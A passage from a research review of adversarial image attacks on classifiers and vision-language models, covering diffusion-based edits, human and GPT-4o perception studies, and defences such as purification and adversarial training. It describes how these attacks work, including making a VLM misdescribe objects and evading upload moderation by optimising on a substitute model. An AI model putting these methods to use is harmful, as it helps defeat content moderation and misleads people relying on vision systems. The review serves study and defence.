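Another attack, also called DiffAttack, defeats defences that clean images with a diffusion model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) warn about the shared name in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of 50 papers.

Another group introduced the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) in 2023. As Fazlija and colleagues describe it, ACA maps the photo into the diffusion model's internal space and searches along a surface of codes that should correspond to natural pictures. Calculating the best direction exactly would require tracing each change through every drawing step, which takes a lot of memory. ACA instead uses a shortcut called the skip gradient, which treats the whole redrawing as one multiplication of the kind in the preview formula. In that formula,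 if the noise estimate stays fixed, raising a noisy value by 1 raises the clean value by 1/√ᾱ_t, or 1.25 in the example above.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, argue that existing methods of this kind change images too much. In one of their examples, the original shows a woman sitting in a sled with a man beside her, and the altered version leaves her out. An edit that removes a person does not preserve the photo's meaning, even if the classifier also mislabels the result.

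SCA, the attack by Pan and colleagues, stores a separate noise pattern for each drawing step, so that the unaltered code reproduces the original much more faithfully. A vision-language model writes a detailed caption to guide the redrawing, and a faster solver cuts the number of steps to between 10 and 20. SCA finds a good direction for changing the code by making small random changes and comparing the redrawn results. When Pan and colleagues put the skip gradient back into SCA, the success rate on the white-box target fell from 89% to 60%, and the average on four other models fell from 57% to 23%. This doesn't show that the skip gradient works as badly in ACA, because the skip gradient's errors grow when there are few steps, as in SCA.

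SCA and ACA transfer almost equally well when the white-box model is excluded, with average success rates of 54.5% to 59.3% for SCA and 54.4% to 59.5% for ACA, depending on the substitute model. Pan and colleagues report better transfer for SCA, at 58% to 63% against 54% to 59%, but their averages include the white-box model for SCA and exclude it for ACA. SCA stays closer to the original image and is faster, taking 9.85 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, against 125.33 for ACA.

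*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) takes another approach to the same trade-off and steers only the last ten drawing steps to save time and protect image quality.

### Sampling from two distributions at once

The attacks above look for one good code. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, instead describe adversarial images as random draws from a probability distribution. Their method, AdvPP, multiplies two distributions:

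p_adv(x′ | x, y_target) ∝ p_vic(x′ | y_target) · p_dis(x′ | x)

p_vic is high for pictures to which the victim classifier gives the target label, and p_dis is high for pictures that mean the same as the original x. The first has the form exp(−c · f), where f is the classifier's error with respect to the target label and c sets how much fooling it matters.

Suppose two redrawn versions of the jacket photo have errors of 0.5 and 1.5. With c at 5, p_vic is e⁵, or about 148, times as high for the first version as for the second. The second is still more likely to be drawn if its p_dis is more than 148 times as high, for instance because the first no longer looks much like the original scene. With c at 20, the ratio of the p_vic values rises to about 485 million, so the classifier's error has far more influence on which version is drawn.

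If p_dis is a bell curve around the original pixels, the formula reduces to a familiar penalty on straight-line distance. Older attacks therefore also rely on an assumption about meaning, that an image loses its original meaning as its pixels move further from the original. AdvPP can instead learn p_dis from examples. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on rotated, shifted and warped copies of each digit, since the digit stays readable after such changes. For ImageNet photos, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on the single photo under attack to generate variations of it. At each generation step, the program estimates the finished picture and shifts the next step slightly in the direction that lowers f.

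On the digits, the method fooled an adversarially trained classifier every time, while three older attacks succeeded 25% to 30% of the time. People still read about nine in ten of the method's images correctly. The perfect score is partly due to the procedure, which rejects failed draws and tries again. Only 18.5% of the images fooled a different adversarially trained network.

On 1,000 ImageNet photos, raising AdvPP's c from 5 to 20 increased white-box success on ResNet50 from 84.5% to 91.3%. Average success against five unfamiliar classifiers and three defended ones rose from 51.6% to 59.6%, below Natural Color Fool's 66.2% in the same test. But human raters found AdvPP's edits harder to spot than those of four colour attacks, though raising c made them more noticeable.

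Zhang and colleagues expect that adversarial training on their images would help against their attack, and they compare the contest between attack and defense to rock-paper-scissors. A designer could train on every known attack, but moving the training data too far from ordinary pictures usually lowers accuracy on them.

### Edits from written instructions

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts with an editor that takes a photo and an instruction such as "make it in snow". The editor has one setting for how closely it keeps to the photo and another for how closely it follows the instruction. The attack replaces each setting with a grid of 4,096 multipliers between 0 and 1, one for every number in the editor's internal code for the image, and adjusts them for up to 200 rounds to raise the classifier's error. A cap on LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network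 extracts from two pictures, keeps the result near the original.

Liu and colleagues tested four fixed instructions, for night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo, on 5,000 ImageNet photos. For a fifth, GPT-4 suggested an edit to suit the scene, based on a machine-written caption. The strongest defended model on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard at the time was 78.9% accurate on unaltered photos, 59.6% under a standard set of norm-bounded attacks and 5.0% under the instructed edits. An undefended model of the same design was 8.4% accurate under the same edits, so adversarial training on noise gave no protection against them.

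These averages can't show how much of the damage comes from the optimisation. A classifier trained on photographs may misread a sketch even if nobody has tuned the sketch to fool it. Some edits also make the correct label unclear. For a photo of a baby's crib, GPT-4 suggested adding a teddy bear. "Teddy" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a model that answered "teddy" for the edited photo would not clearly be wrong. Under Fazlija and colleagues' proposed definition, the attack would count only if people still mostly answered "crib".

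### Attacks that need only the verdict

All of these methods calculate directions from a model's internals, but someone attacking a service may learn only whether it accepted the picture. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wang and Cullina, presents AdvDiffEdit for this case. The attacker starts with a moderate noise level, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tries up to 50 random noise patterns. The program makes a one-step preview from each pattern and submits it to the target. Once a preview changes the verdict, the program varies the noise slightly and keeps any variant that still works and is closer to the original photo. It then redraws the picture in full and submits it again.

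If the full redrawing undoes the effect, the program repeats the procedure with less noise. If none of the patterns works, it adds more noise, up to a cap of 0.6. The attempt counts as a failure if it would need more than that, because the picture would differ too much from the original.

AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photos, using roughly 1,000 queries per image. Wang and Cullina then tested the same altered images on other classifiers. In the table below, ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, and HopSkipJump is an older attack that also needs only the classifier's decision but alters pixels directly. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

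| Attack (made on ResNet-50) | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries | 92.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 42.6 |
| ColorFool | 90.4 | 41.6 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 89.6 | 71.4 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| ACA | 88.8 | 65.2 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| DiffAttack | 96.3 | 75.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 | 32.2 |
| AdvDiffEdit | 96.8 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 24.1 |

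HopSkipJump's transfer rates are about what unaltered photos would produce, since these three models mislabelled 3.5% to 12.1% of such photos in Pan and colleagues' tests. The diffusion attacks do much better, but their lead over Natural Color Fool is almost entirely on the transformers. On MobileNetV2, a small older network, the best colour attack matches AdvDiffEdit and beats ACA.

Wang and Cullina present their method, AdvDiffEdit, as the only one that needs just the target model's labels and also transfers well to other models. The 2018 hue-shift attack belongs in that comparison because it also needs only labels, and it makes at most 1,000 tries. In Pan and colleagues' tests, hue-shifted images made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 63% of the time, ViT-B 35% and Swin-B 20%. AdvDiffEdit does better on all three, but by less than the comparison with HopSkipJump suggests.

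The defence tests used images made using ViT-B. AdvDiffEdit's images still fooled four adversarially trained classifiers 46% to 62% of the time, about as often as ACA's did. After noise removal, 46% of the attacks still worked, compared with 52% after random resizing and padding and 67.5% after cleaning with a diffusion model. HopSkipJump's success rate was 18% after the diffusion cleaning but 2% after noise removal, so the diffusion cleaning probably caused some of the errors itself.

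The attack depends on heavy redrawing. Without the refinement stage, it succeeded on 97.3% of images when the noise level was capped at 0.6, 35.5% when it was capped at 0.4, and 5.6% when it was capped at 0.3. Many of the successful images must therefore have received enough noise that much of their original detail could change.

A platform could easily notice an account that uploads a thousand versions of a prohibited photo, though a thousand queries per image may be practical in a laboratory. The transfer results suggest that an attacker could draw less attention by searching on a substitute model and uploading only the finished picture. But as in most of the colour tests, any wrong label counted as a success, and changing a picture's label from "prohibited" to "allowed" may take a larger edit.

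### Gains and costs of redrawing

The clearest advantage of generative editors is that they can make a wider range of edits. A colour attack can turn a wall green, for example, but it can't add snow. The wider range seems to help attacks transfer to transformers, where pure recolouring does worst. Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey includes 18 papers on attacking image classifiers, face matchers and object detectors. The edits in those papers include generated make-up and T-shirt patterns that hide the wearer from a person detector.

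Texture also improves, though mostly compared with noise attacks. Wang and Cullina used FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, to compare the altered images with the originals. AdvDiffEdit scored 68, against 115 for HopSkipJump, whose images often look grainy. But the colour attacks ColorFool and Natural Color Fool scored 72 and 71, so the improvement over them was small. LPIPS gave a different ranking, with HopSkipJump closest to the originals at 0.04 and AdvDiffEdit at 0.14.

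It is less certain whether generators reduce the skill an attacker needs. Anyone can write an instruction such as "make it at night", and 22 of the 50 papers in the survey come with public code. But Instruct2Attack also requires hundreds of redrawings and a victim or substitute model whose internals the attacker can use. These experiments measured success rates when experts ran the attacks, and none tested what an untrained person could do with the tools.

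Computing time has become less of an obstacle. In Pan and colleagues' tests, SCA took 9.85 seconds per image, about as long as Natural Color Fool (10.45) and the hue shift (8.80). AdvPP is an exception because it has to fine-tune a model for every photo.

Loss of detail is harder to avoid. Even in the picture that Pan and colleagues chose to show SCA's fidelity, the text on a coffee cup has changed. That would not matter if the image only had to remain recognisable as a cup, but it would matter to a spammer whose advert contains a telephone number. Faces often have to be preserved too, and the AdvPP test provides little evidence on this because Zhang and colleagues left out photos of people for ethical reasons.

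Programs that rate a picture's quality without seeing the original are a poor check on such drift, because a woman can disappear from a sled without lowering the score. Several of these programs rated ACA's images higher than the untouched photos. On one scale, the originals averaged 5.15 and ACA's versions 5.54. Pan and colleagues point out that such programs often learn from retouched photos and so give higher scores to a retouched look.

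Comparisons with the original are also inconclusive. Pan and colleagues gave ACA an average LPIPS distance of 0.597, the worst of ten attacks, whereas Wang and Cullina measured 0.137, practically the same as SCA's 0.136. Both teams used ImageNet sets of 1,000 photos. The settings, substitute model or version of LPIPS may differ, but a fourfold gap means that how badly ACA appears to distort pictures depends at least partly on how each team ran it.

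### Models that describe pictures in words

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so an attacker may want it to give a particular false description rather than any wrong label. Such models usually contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language part to use. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents AdvDiffVLM, which adjusts the image towards the target's meaning at each step of generation. It uses several substitute models to estimate the adjustment, and masks to spread the change across the picture so that the target doesn't visibly appear in one spot.

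AdvDiffVLM generated adversarial images five to ten times faster than the attacks it was compared with, and its images transferred better to other models. Its targets included GPT-4V and other commercial systems that newer models have since replaced. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard it as the first attack on commercial vision-language models to steer the image generation process itself. Most of the ten papers they list in this area use a diffusion model only to supply pictures for another attack, and attacks in this area remain weak against closed commercial models.

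The same technique can protect the person in the photo. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) uses a diffusion editor to move a picture's encoded meaning away from the original, so that automated systems can't easily extract private information from the picture.

Attackers don't need a generator for any of this. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used small pixel changes to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (September 2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, showed that an attack can work even when no colour value shifts by more than 4/255, so the red jacket's value of 200 could move only between 196 and 204. Their target, Qwen3-VL, divides a picture into small blocks and passes a set of numbers for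 each block to its language part. The attack adjusts the pixels until each block's numbers resemble those for the block in the same position in another picture.

The test used 469 pairs of photos. For a dog photo altered to read as a cat, the attack fully succeeded only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. At a limit of 4/255, 38.2% of the images fully succeeded, and the model confirmed the false object in 80.6%. Doubling the limit raised full success to 64.4%. A more conventional attack, which trained the image to make the model give one chosen answer, levelled off at about 24%, largely because the model still reported the real object when asked about it directly. Partial failures could also mislead, because the model often merged the two pictures into one believable scene. This merging also occurred in a successful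 case, where the model described the false cat as lying on the sunlit steps from the real dog's photo.

Everyday-looking edits and faint noise can therefore both mislead a current model, and noise this faint leaves the picture's text and faces intact. The noise attack requires white-box access, which is realistic for an open model like Qwen3-VL but not for a closed one. A single AI judge scored the answers, with no human check. The images went straight into the model, with no compression or rescaling after the attack. A platform that recompresses uploads might erase such small changes, as JPEG compression did with much of the noise in the FilterFool study. But the attack's calculations already include the model's own image preparation, and an attacker who knew how a platform compresses uploads could try to include that too.

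## Experiments on whether people notice the edits

Researchers who invent adversarial edits usually claim that the altered pictures look natural, but few have tested this on people. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) found only a few human tests of unrestricted attacks, none of which they considered statistically adequate. They proposed a standard experiment, which became SCOOTER. When they ran it, people rated the pictures from every attack as clearly more modified than ordinary photos. An earlier user study had found that people could barely tell such pictures from real ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams set up their experiments.

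### The SCOOTER experiment

Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They tested six attacks in separate experiments, with 50 to 74 people in each. Three of the attacks recolour a photo (the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three redraw it with a diffusion model (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). Every participant rated 50 original photos and 50 altered ones, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The program picked the two sets independently, so on average a participant saw both versions of only about one photo.

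Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made these practice edits in an ordinary online photo editor to avoid favouring any attack. The main task included six attention checks, three with badly corrupted pictures and three with written instructions in the picture, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of them. This screening improves the data, but it also selects people who are good at spotting edits.

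The 2024 plan was to recruit about 690 people per attack, enough for at least ten ratings of every image. Fazlija and colleagues later decided that 50 were enough, after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of the original photos in these groups was always within 0.2 of the average in the full experiment, and they chose 0.2 as the margin for treating two averages as equivalent. But no experiment had more than 74 people, so the random groups overlapped heavily, and entirely separate groups might differ by more.

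### Testing for equivalence

Researchers usually compare two sets of ratings by testing whether their averages differ. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that people can't tell the pictures apart, because a small study will often miss a difference that exists. The inventors of an attack could therefore improve their chances of a good result on this kind of test by recruiting fewer people. Suppose ten raters score the originals 0.3 points higher on average, with a margin of error of 0.5 either way. The true difference could then be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. That range includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a gap four times SCOOTER's margin.

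An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let

d = μ_original − μ_altered

be the true difference between the average ratings. The test starts from the assumption that the two kinds of picture differ by more than the margin, and the attack passes only if the data rule out both d < −0.2 and d > 0.2. The study with ten raters would fail, because its data can't rule out a gap of 0.8. Fazlija and colleagues applied the test to a statistical model that allows for some raters being more suspicious than others and for each person seeing different pictures.

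For all six attacks, the p-value for ruling out d > 0.2 was 1.000, which means that the observed gap was far above the margin. Failing an equivalence test doesn't always mean that people can tell the pictures apart, since a study can also fail because it is too small, but that doesn't explain these results.

### Results for the six attacks

The table gives the average ratings and the share of the 2,966 photos on which each attack fooled the hardened ResNet-50 described earlier.

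| Attack | Altered photos | Original photos | Gap | Model fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8 |

AdvPP came closest to passing, but its gap was more than five times the margin. Its average of −0.52 is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". Natural Color Fool's edits were the most obvious, and its pictures also fooled the model by far the most often.

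The attacks left different traces. cAdv added distinct patches of colour, while the hue shift tended towards a subtler grey. DiffAttack altered edges in the background and often made textures unrealistically smooth or damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed background objects. ACA produced practically new pictures, with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail.

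Fazlija and colleagues conclude that how well an attack fools the model is unrelated to how well it fools people. Their figures, however, suggest a trade-off across methods. Ranking the six attacks by gap and by success rate gives a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. The more effective attacks therefore tended to be easier to see, though six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off.

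The comparison between attacks is also uneven because participants rated only the pictures that had fooled the model, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool but only 241 for AdvPP. AdvPP's pictures may have come mostly from photos that needed little change, while Natural Color Fool's included many harder cases. Someone who wants to post a particular photo can't switch to an easier one. An attacker with many suitable photos can upload the most convincing result, but an average rating does not show how convincing that result would be.

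A seventh experiment, with another 50 people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, a 2023 attack that uses a group of substitute models to search for the smallest change that will transfer to other models. The altered pictures averaged −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and the originals averaged 0.49. The attack also failed the equivalence test, and it fooled the hardened model on only 108 photos (3.6%).

People trusted the original photos less when the altered ones were harder to spot. Ratings of the originals averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the six main experiments, but 0.59 alongside AdvPP's pictures and 0.72 alongside ACA's. Lower ratings for real photos therefore account for nearly 0.4 points of AdvPP's smaller gap between original and altered pictures. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took about eight seconds per picture, compared with about six in the others. Different people took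 part in each experiment, which may explain some of the drop in ratings, but the drop is larger than any variation in the simulated groups. A subtle attack might similarly make moderators more suspicious of honest uploads.

### GPT-4o and quality scores as stand-ins for people

A SCOOTER experiment costs about $293 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues looked for cheaper substitutes. They gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, much the same written instructions as the participants received and asked it to rate each image on the same scale. Rating a full set of 2,966 images this way would cost about $5. They also ranked the attacks on eight automatic measures of quality and similarity, giving five points for first place and none for last.

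| Attack | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o correct (%) | Quality points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89 | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89 | 21 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29 | 17 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61 | 11 |

GPT-4o gave 96% of the original photos a positive rating and caught most of the pictures from four attacks. But it gave only 29% of AdvPP's pictures a negative rating, and on average it rated them more likely real than modified. GPT-4o can reject crude attacks cheaply, but a pass from it is weak evidence that people would be fooled. Much newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its score doesn't show what current models would detect.

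Natural Color Fool, the most obvious attack, ranked well ahead of the others on the quality measures, and AdvPP and ACA ranked last. The number of pictures may partly explain this. One of the eight measures is the Fréchet distance, which compares two sets of images and tends to be worse for small sets. Natural Color Fool had the largest set and the best distance, at 147, while the two smallest sets, from the hue shift and AdvPP, had the worst, at 1,329 and 1,865.

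A second analysis avoids this problem by using measures that score each altered picture against its own original. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of these measures with people's ratings of the same pictures. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings for the hue shift, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. Each AdvPP picture had about ten ratings, so too few ratings can't explain the AdvPP result. LPIPS was among the 15, so the low LPIPS distances that some attack papers report are weak evidence that people would not notice the edits.

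### An earlier study with the opposite result

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv and their texture attack, tAdv, on 598 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks. In each trial, a worker saw an altered picture and an unaltered one together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. An attack's score was the share of trials in which workers chose the altered picture, which would be 0.5 if they couldn't tell the difference. Versions of cAdv scored 0.43 to 0.48, and versions of tAdv scored 0.41 to 0.43. Two faint-noise attacks scored about 0.50, but strong noise scored 0.33. Bhattad and colleagues concluded that their pictures were photorealistic.

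If everyone who noticed an edit chose the other picture and everyone else guessed, these scores would mean that people noticed it in about 5% to 19% of pairs. But the workers' choices also depended heavily on the subject. With one of the faint-noise attacks, they chose the altered picture 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% when it showed a photocopier. If they were comparing two versions of the same photo, they should have chosen the altered one about 50% of the time for every subject. Apparently many pairs showed different photos, and workers often chose the subject they liked better. Such choices pull an attack's average towards 50% whether or not its edits are visible.

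Bhattad and colleagues also asked about realism, which was much easier on the attacker because a filtered photo can still look realistic. SCOOTER's instructions specifically listed Instagram and Snapchat filters, greyscale and unusual colouring as modifications. Its participants had also practised on edited examples and could take as long as they liked. Bhattad and colleagues excluded only workers who finished the whole task in under 30 seconds.

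The two studies also used different photos and target models. Bhattad and colleagues used 200 altered pictures per attack from ten classes, while SCOOTER covered nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their target was an ordinary ResNet50, which is easier to fool than SCOOTER's hardened model. cAdv keeps adjusting the colours until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, so a more resistant target can lead to stranger colours. Fazlija and colleagues saw the same kinds of colour patches in the original paper's examples, but less pronounced. They suggest that the hardened model may explain the difference, or that the inventors of the attacks may have picked flattering examples.

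Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Both results could be correct, since a picture can look realistic at a glance and still look edited to a trained viewer who has time to study it.

The hue shift shows how much judgments of an attack can depend on the setting. Bhattad and colleagues called its pictures unrealistic and easy to distinguish, but didn't include them in their user study. In SCOOTER, hue-shifted pictures looked less modified than cAdv's. The attack succeeded on only one photo in seven, and since it tries mild saturation changes first, those photos probably needed only a mild edit.

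### Camouflage on cars

Some adversarial edits are made to physical objects, such as a pattern on a car that stops a detector from recognising the car. Anyone nearby can see these patterns, so their inventors often try to make them look like ordinary decoration. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 such attacks and found that 20 papers claimed a natural or inconspicuous result. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people.

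Li and colleagues made 2,688 pictures of cars in a driving simulator, using five attacks and varying the distance, viewing angle and lighting. They showed the pictures to 126 people recruited on campus. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the person looked, and the person then rated it from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). The most natural attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for cars with no pattern. People gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed on the car, which suggests that conspicuous patterns drew their attention.

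Viewing conditions could change an attack's rating by up to 35%. The UPC attack was rated more natural than the AdvCam attack over the whole set, but less natural from ten metres away. Researchers who test their own attack from only one angle can therefore get a misleadingly good result, even if they test a rival attack from the same angle.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* that participants had to judge whether each picture was "natural and beautiful", so these ratings don't measure suspicion. Someone could give a low rating to a car with a large cartoon face on it without thinking anything was wrong. Participants also disagreed a good deal. Even after Li and colleagues removed the ratings that fitted worst with the rest, a standard measure of agreement reached only 0.34 out of 1.

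Existing automatic scores also matched people's ratings poorly. The best had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, and LPIPS had 0.11. Li and colleagues trained a program on the ratings and the eye-tracking data, and it reached 0.75. Its correlation fell to 0.43 on photos of a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it, so a score calibrated to people's ratings in one setting may not work as well in another.

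### Looking for edits and moderating uploads

SCOOTER gives strong evidence against calling these attacks imperceptible, at least when the target is a hardened model. The gaps were large for both men and women, in every age group and at every time of day. But the advertisement for the study asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, and half the photos people rated were altered. Moderators, by contrast, normally look for prohibited content, and very few of the pictures they see will be adversarial.

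Even people looking for fakes can miss pictures that come straight from an image generator. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from over 12,500 players of an online quiz, who had to say whether a picture was real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. SCOOTER uses a different scale, but its averages of around −1.7 are unlikely to come from guessing. Perhaps altering an image to fool a classifier leaves traces that ordinary image generation avoids.

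The hardened target probably matters more for some attacks than for others. Against a weaker model, the hue shift would stop sooner and produce milder pictures. ACA makes a fixed number of adjustments and redraws the whole photo whatever the target, so its results might look much the same. Fazlija and colleagues tested the pictures on four ordinary classifiers to try to rule out the target as an explanation. They found almost no relation between how real a picture looked and how many of the four it fooled. But the attacks had made all these pictures to fool the hardened model, so this test can't show how visible the edits would be in attacks on an ordinary one.

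SCOOTER's comparison photos were also unusually clean. Fazlija and colleagues removed pictures with watermarks, coloured borders, filters and other visible changes. They could use the model's three easiest photos as they were in only 447 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, though they rejected some of the others because they were too small or showed computer graphics. A social media feed contains far more filters and retouching than this selection. A fairer test of visual plausibility would add a third group, photos with harmless edits, and check whether the adversarial ones looked odder. Li and colleagues used such a control, a car with an ordinary picture painted on it and no attack, though their main comparison was with unpainted cars.

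When harmless edits are common, a moderator who notices an edit has little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 uploads have a filter or retouching and another ten are adversarial. A moderator who noticed every edit would find 3,010 edited images, of which only about 0.3% were attacks. To pick out those ten, the moderator would need a sign that distinguishes an attack from a harmless edit, and SCOOTER's participants did not have to look for one.

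A moderator may not need to notice the edit, because they can remove a picture for showing something prohibited, whatever its colours. An obvious edit may still help the platform by prompting someone to investigate the account or improve the filter. But the decision on a single upload depends more on whether people can still see what the picture shows, and SCOOTER did not ask participants that. This gap is particularly relevant to ACA, because its pictures only vaguely resembled the originals.

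No published experiment appears to have tested whether working moderators notice adversarial images. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) showed reviewers greyscale or blurred pictures in a live review system, but did so to test ways of protecting them from distressing material. They measured decision quality, time taken and the reviewers' mood. Greyscale significantly changed the emotional impact, while a full blur made the work difficult. A moderator working in greyscale would see little or nothing of a colour attack such as cAdv, which leaves lightness unchanged, but could still recognise what the picture shows.

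## Tests of automated defences and detectors

A platform can defend against adversarial images automatically by cleaning every upload before classifying it, training the classifier to resist attacks, or running a separate detector that looks for signs of an attack. Researchers have tested these defences mostly against faint noise, often with very good results. But most of the defences depend on assumptions that ordinary-looking edits violate.

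### Cleaning the upload

Compression and smoothing help mainly against fine noise, and even then their strength matters. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests three programs that detect AI-generated images. Light JPEG compression slightly improved their performance under attack because it damaged the attacker's changes. Heavier compression did more harm than good, and blur had a similar effect. These detectors themselves depend on faint traces in the image, so a nudity classifier, which doesn't, would probably tolerate more compression.

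A diffusion model can clean a picture more selectively. The defender adds enough random noise to the upload to mask the attacker's change, and the model then removes both. This works only if the attacker's change is small compared with the added noise.

The mixing formula from the section on generative editors shows why recolouring survives. Suppose the defender applies it directly to the pixels, on a scale from −1 to 1, with ᾱ at 0.9. The added noise has a typical size of √0.1, or about 0.32. An attack that changes each value by 8/255 of the full range shrinks to 0.06 in the mixture, a fifth of the noise. Turning the red jacket blue shifts its red and blue values by 1.19, almost four times the noise. The whole jacket shifts together, so the average over neighbouring pixels is still clearly blue. Blue jackets are also common in photographs, so the model is unlikely to make this one red again.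 More noise could erase the colour, but it could also erase faces, text or whatever made the picture prohibited.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that neither cleaning images with a diffusion model nor adversarial training protected detectors of AI-generated images from faint noise.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training looks for the classifier weights w that minimise the average of

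max L( f_w(x′), y )  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

over the training photos. For each photo x, the program first searches for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that changed photo. The classifier learns nothing directly about changes outside the limit, such as those of Natural Color Fool.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy under some attacks when there are few training examples, as *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* shows. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models than attacks made on ordinary ones, so publishing a hardened model may help attackers develop attacks on other systems.

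Most evaluations also assume that the attacker has the defender's data and type of model. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. "DUMB" refers to dataset sources, model architecture and class balance. They trained 72 classifiers to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google, used three model architectures, and varied the class balance from 50:50 to 20:80. They then attacked each model and tested the resulting images on all the models for the same task.

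The optimised attacks transferred poorly between different model designs. In those cases, simple edits such as blur, greyscale or a black square often worked as well or better. Over all conditions, a simple edit beat an optimised attack in 79 of 336 comparisons for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. But the rules allowed quite visible damage to the images, and the black square was the most effective simple edit.

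In the men-and-women task, when one class made up only 20% of the victim model's training data, pictures of that class were easy to disguise as the common class, but the reverse was very hard. Attackers who want to disguise prohibited pictures as permitted ones therefore have the easier task if the moderation model was trained on data in which prohibited pictures are rare.

### Does adversarial training pay?

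The 2023 study did not test defences. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, added nine kinds of adversarial training and ran over 130,000 evaluations. They measured the benefit as

(success rate before training − success rate after) / success rate before

If training cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 10%, the benefit is 80%. A rise from 4% to 6% gives a benefit of −50%, even though the attack still rarely succeeds.

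The benefit was negative in 20.5% of the comparisons, averaging −36% in those cases. These failures are less serious than they look because 73% of them involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time, and only 1.4% involved the strongest attacks. The most effective method, which generates increasingly strong attacks during training, reduced some attacks' success by up to 97%. Most of the methods hardly changed accuracy on unaltered photos.

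Marchiori and colleagues report that failures were concentrated where the attacker's and defender's models differed. The two sides had the same data source but different model designs and class balances in 32% of failures, and they matched on everything in only 1.6%. However, the first situation made up a quarter of all pairings and the second only one in 24. Adjusting for this gives a failure rate of roughly 26% in the first situation and 8% in the second. The same calculation gives 24% to 27% for the other situations where the model designs differed, and 11% to 12% for those where the designs matched but something else did not. Model design therefore seems to matter more than data source.

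*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the approach to five detectors of manipulated faces. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misjudged, averaged over three attacks that changed pixel values by at most 9/255.

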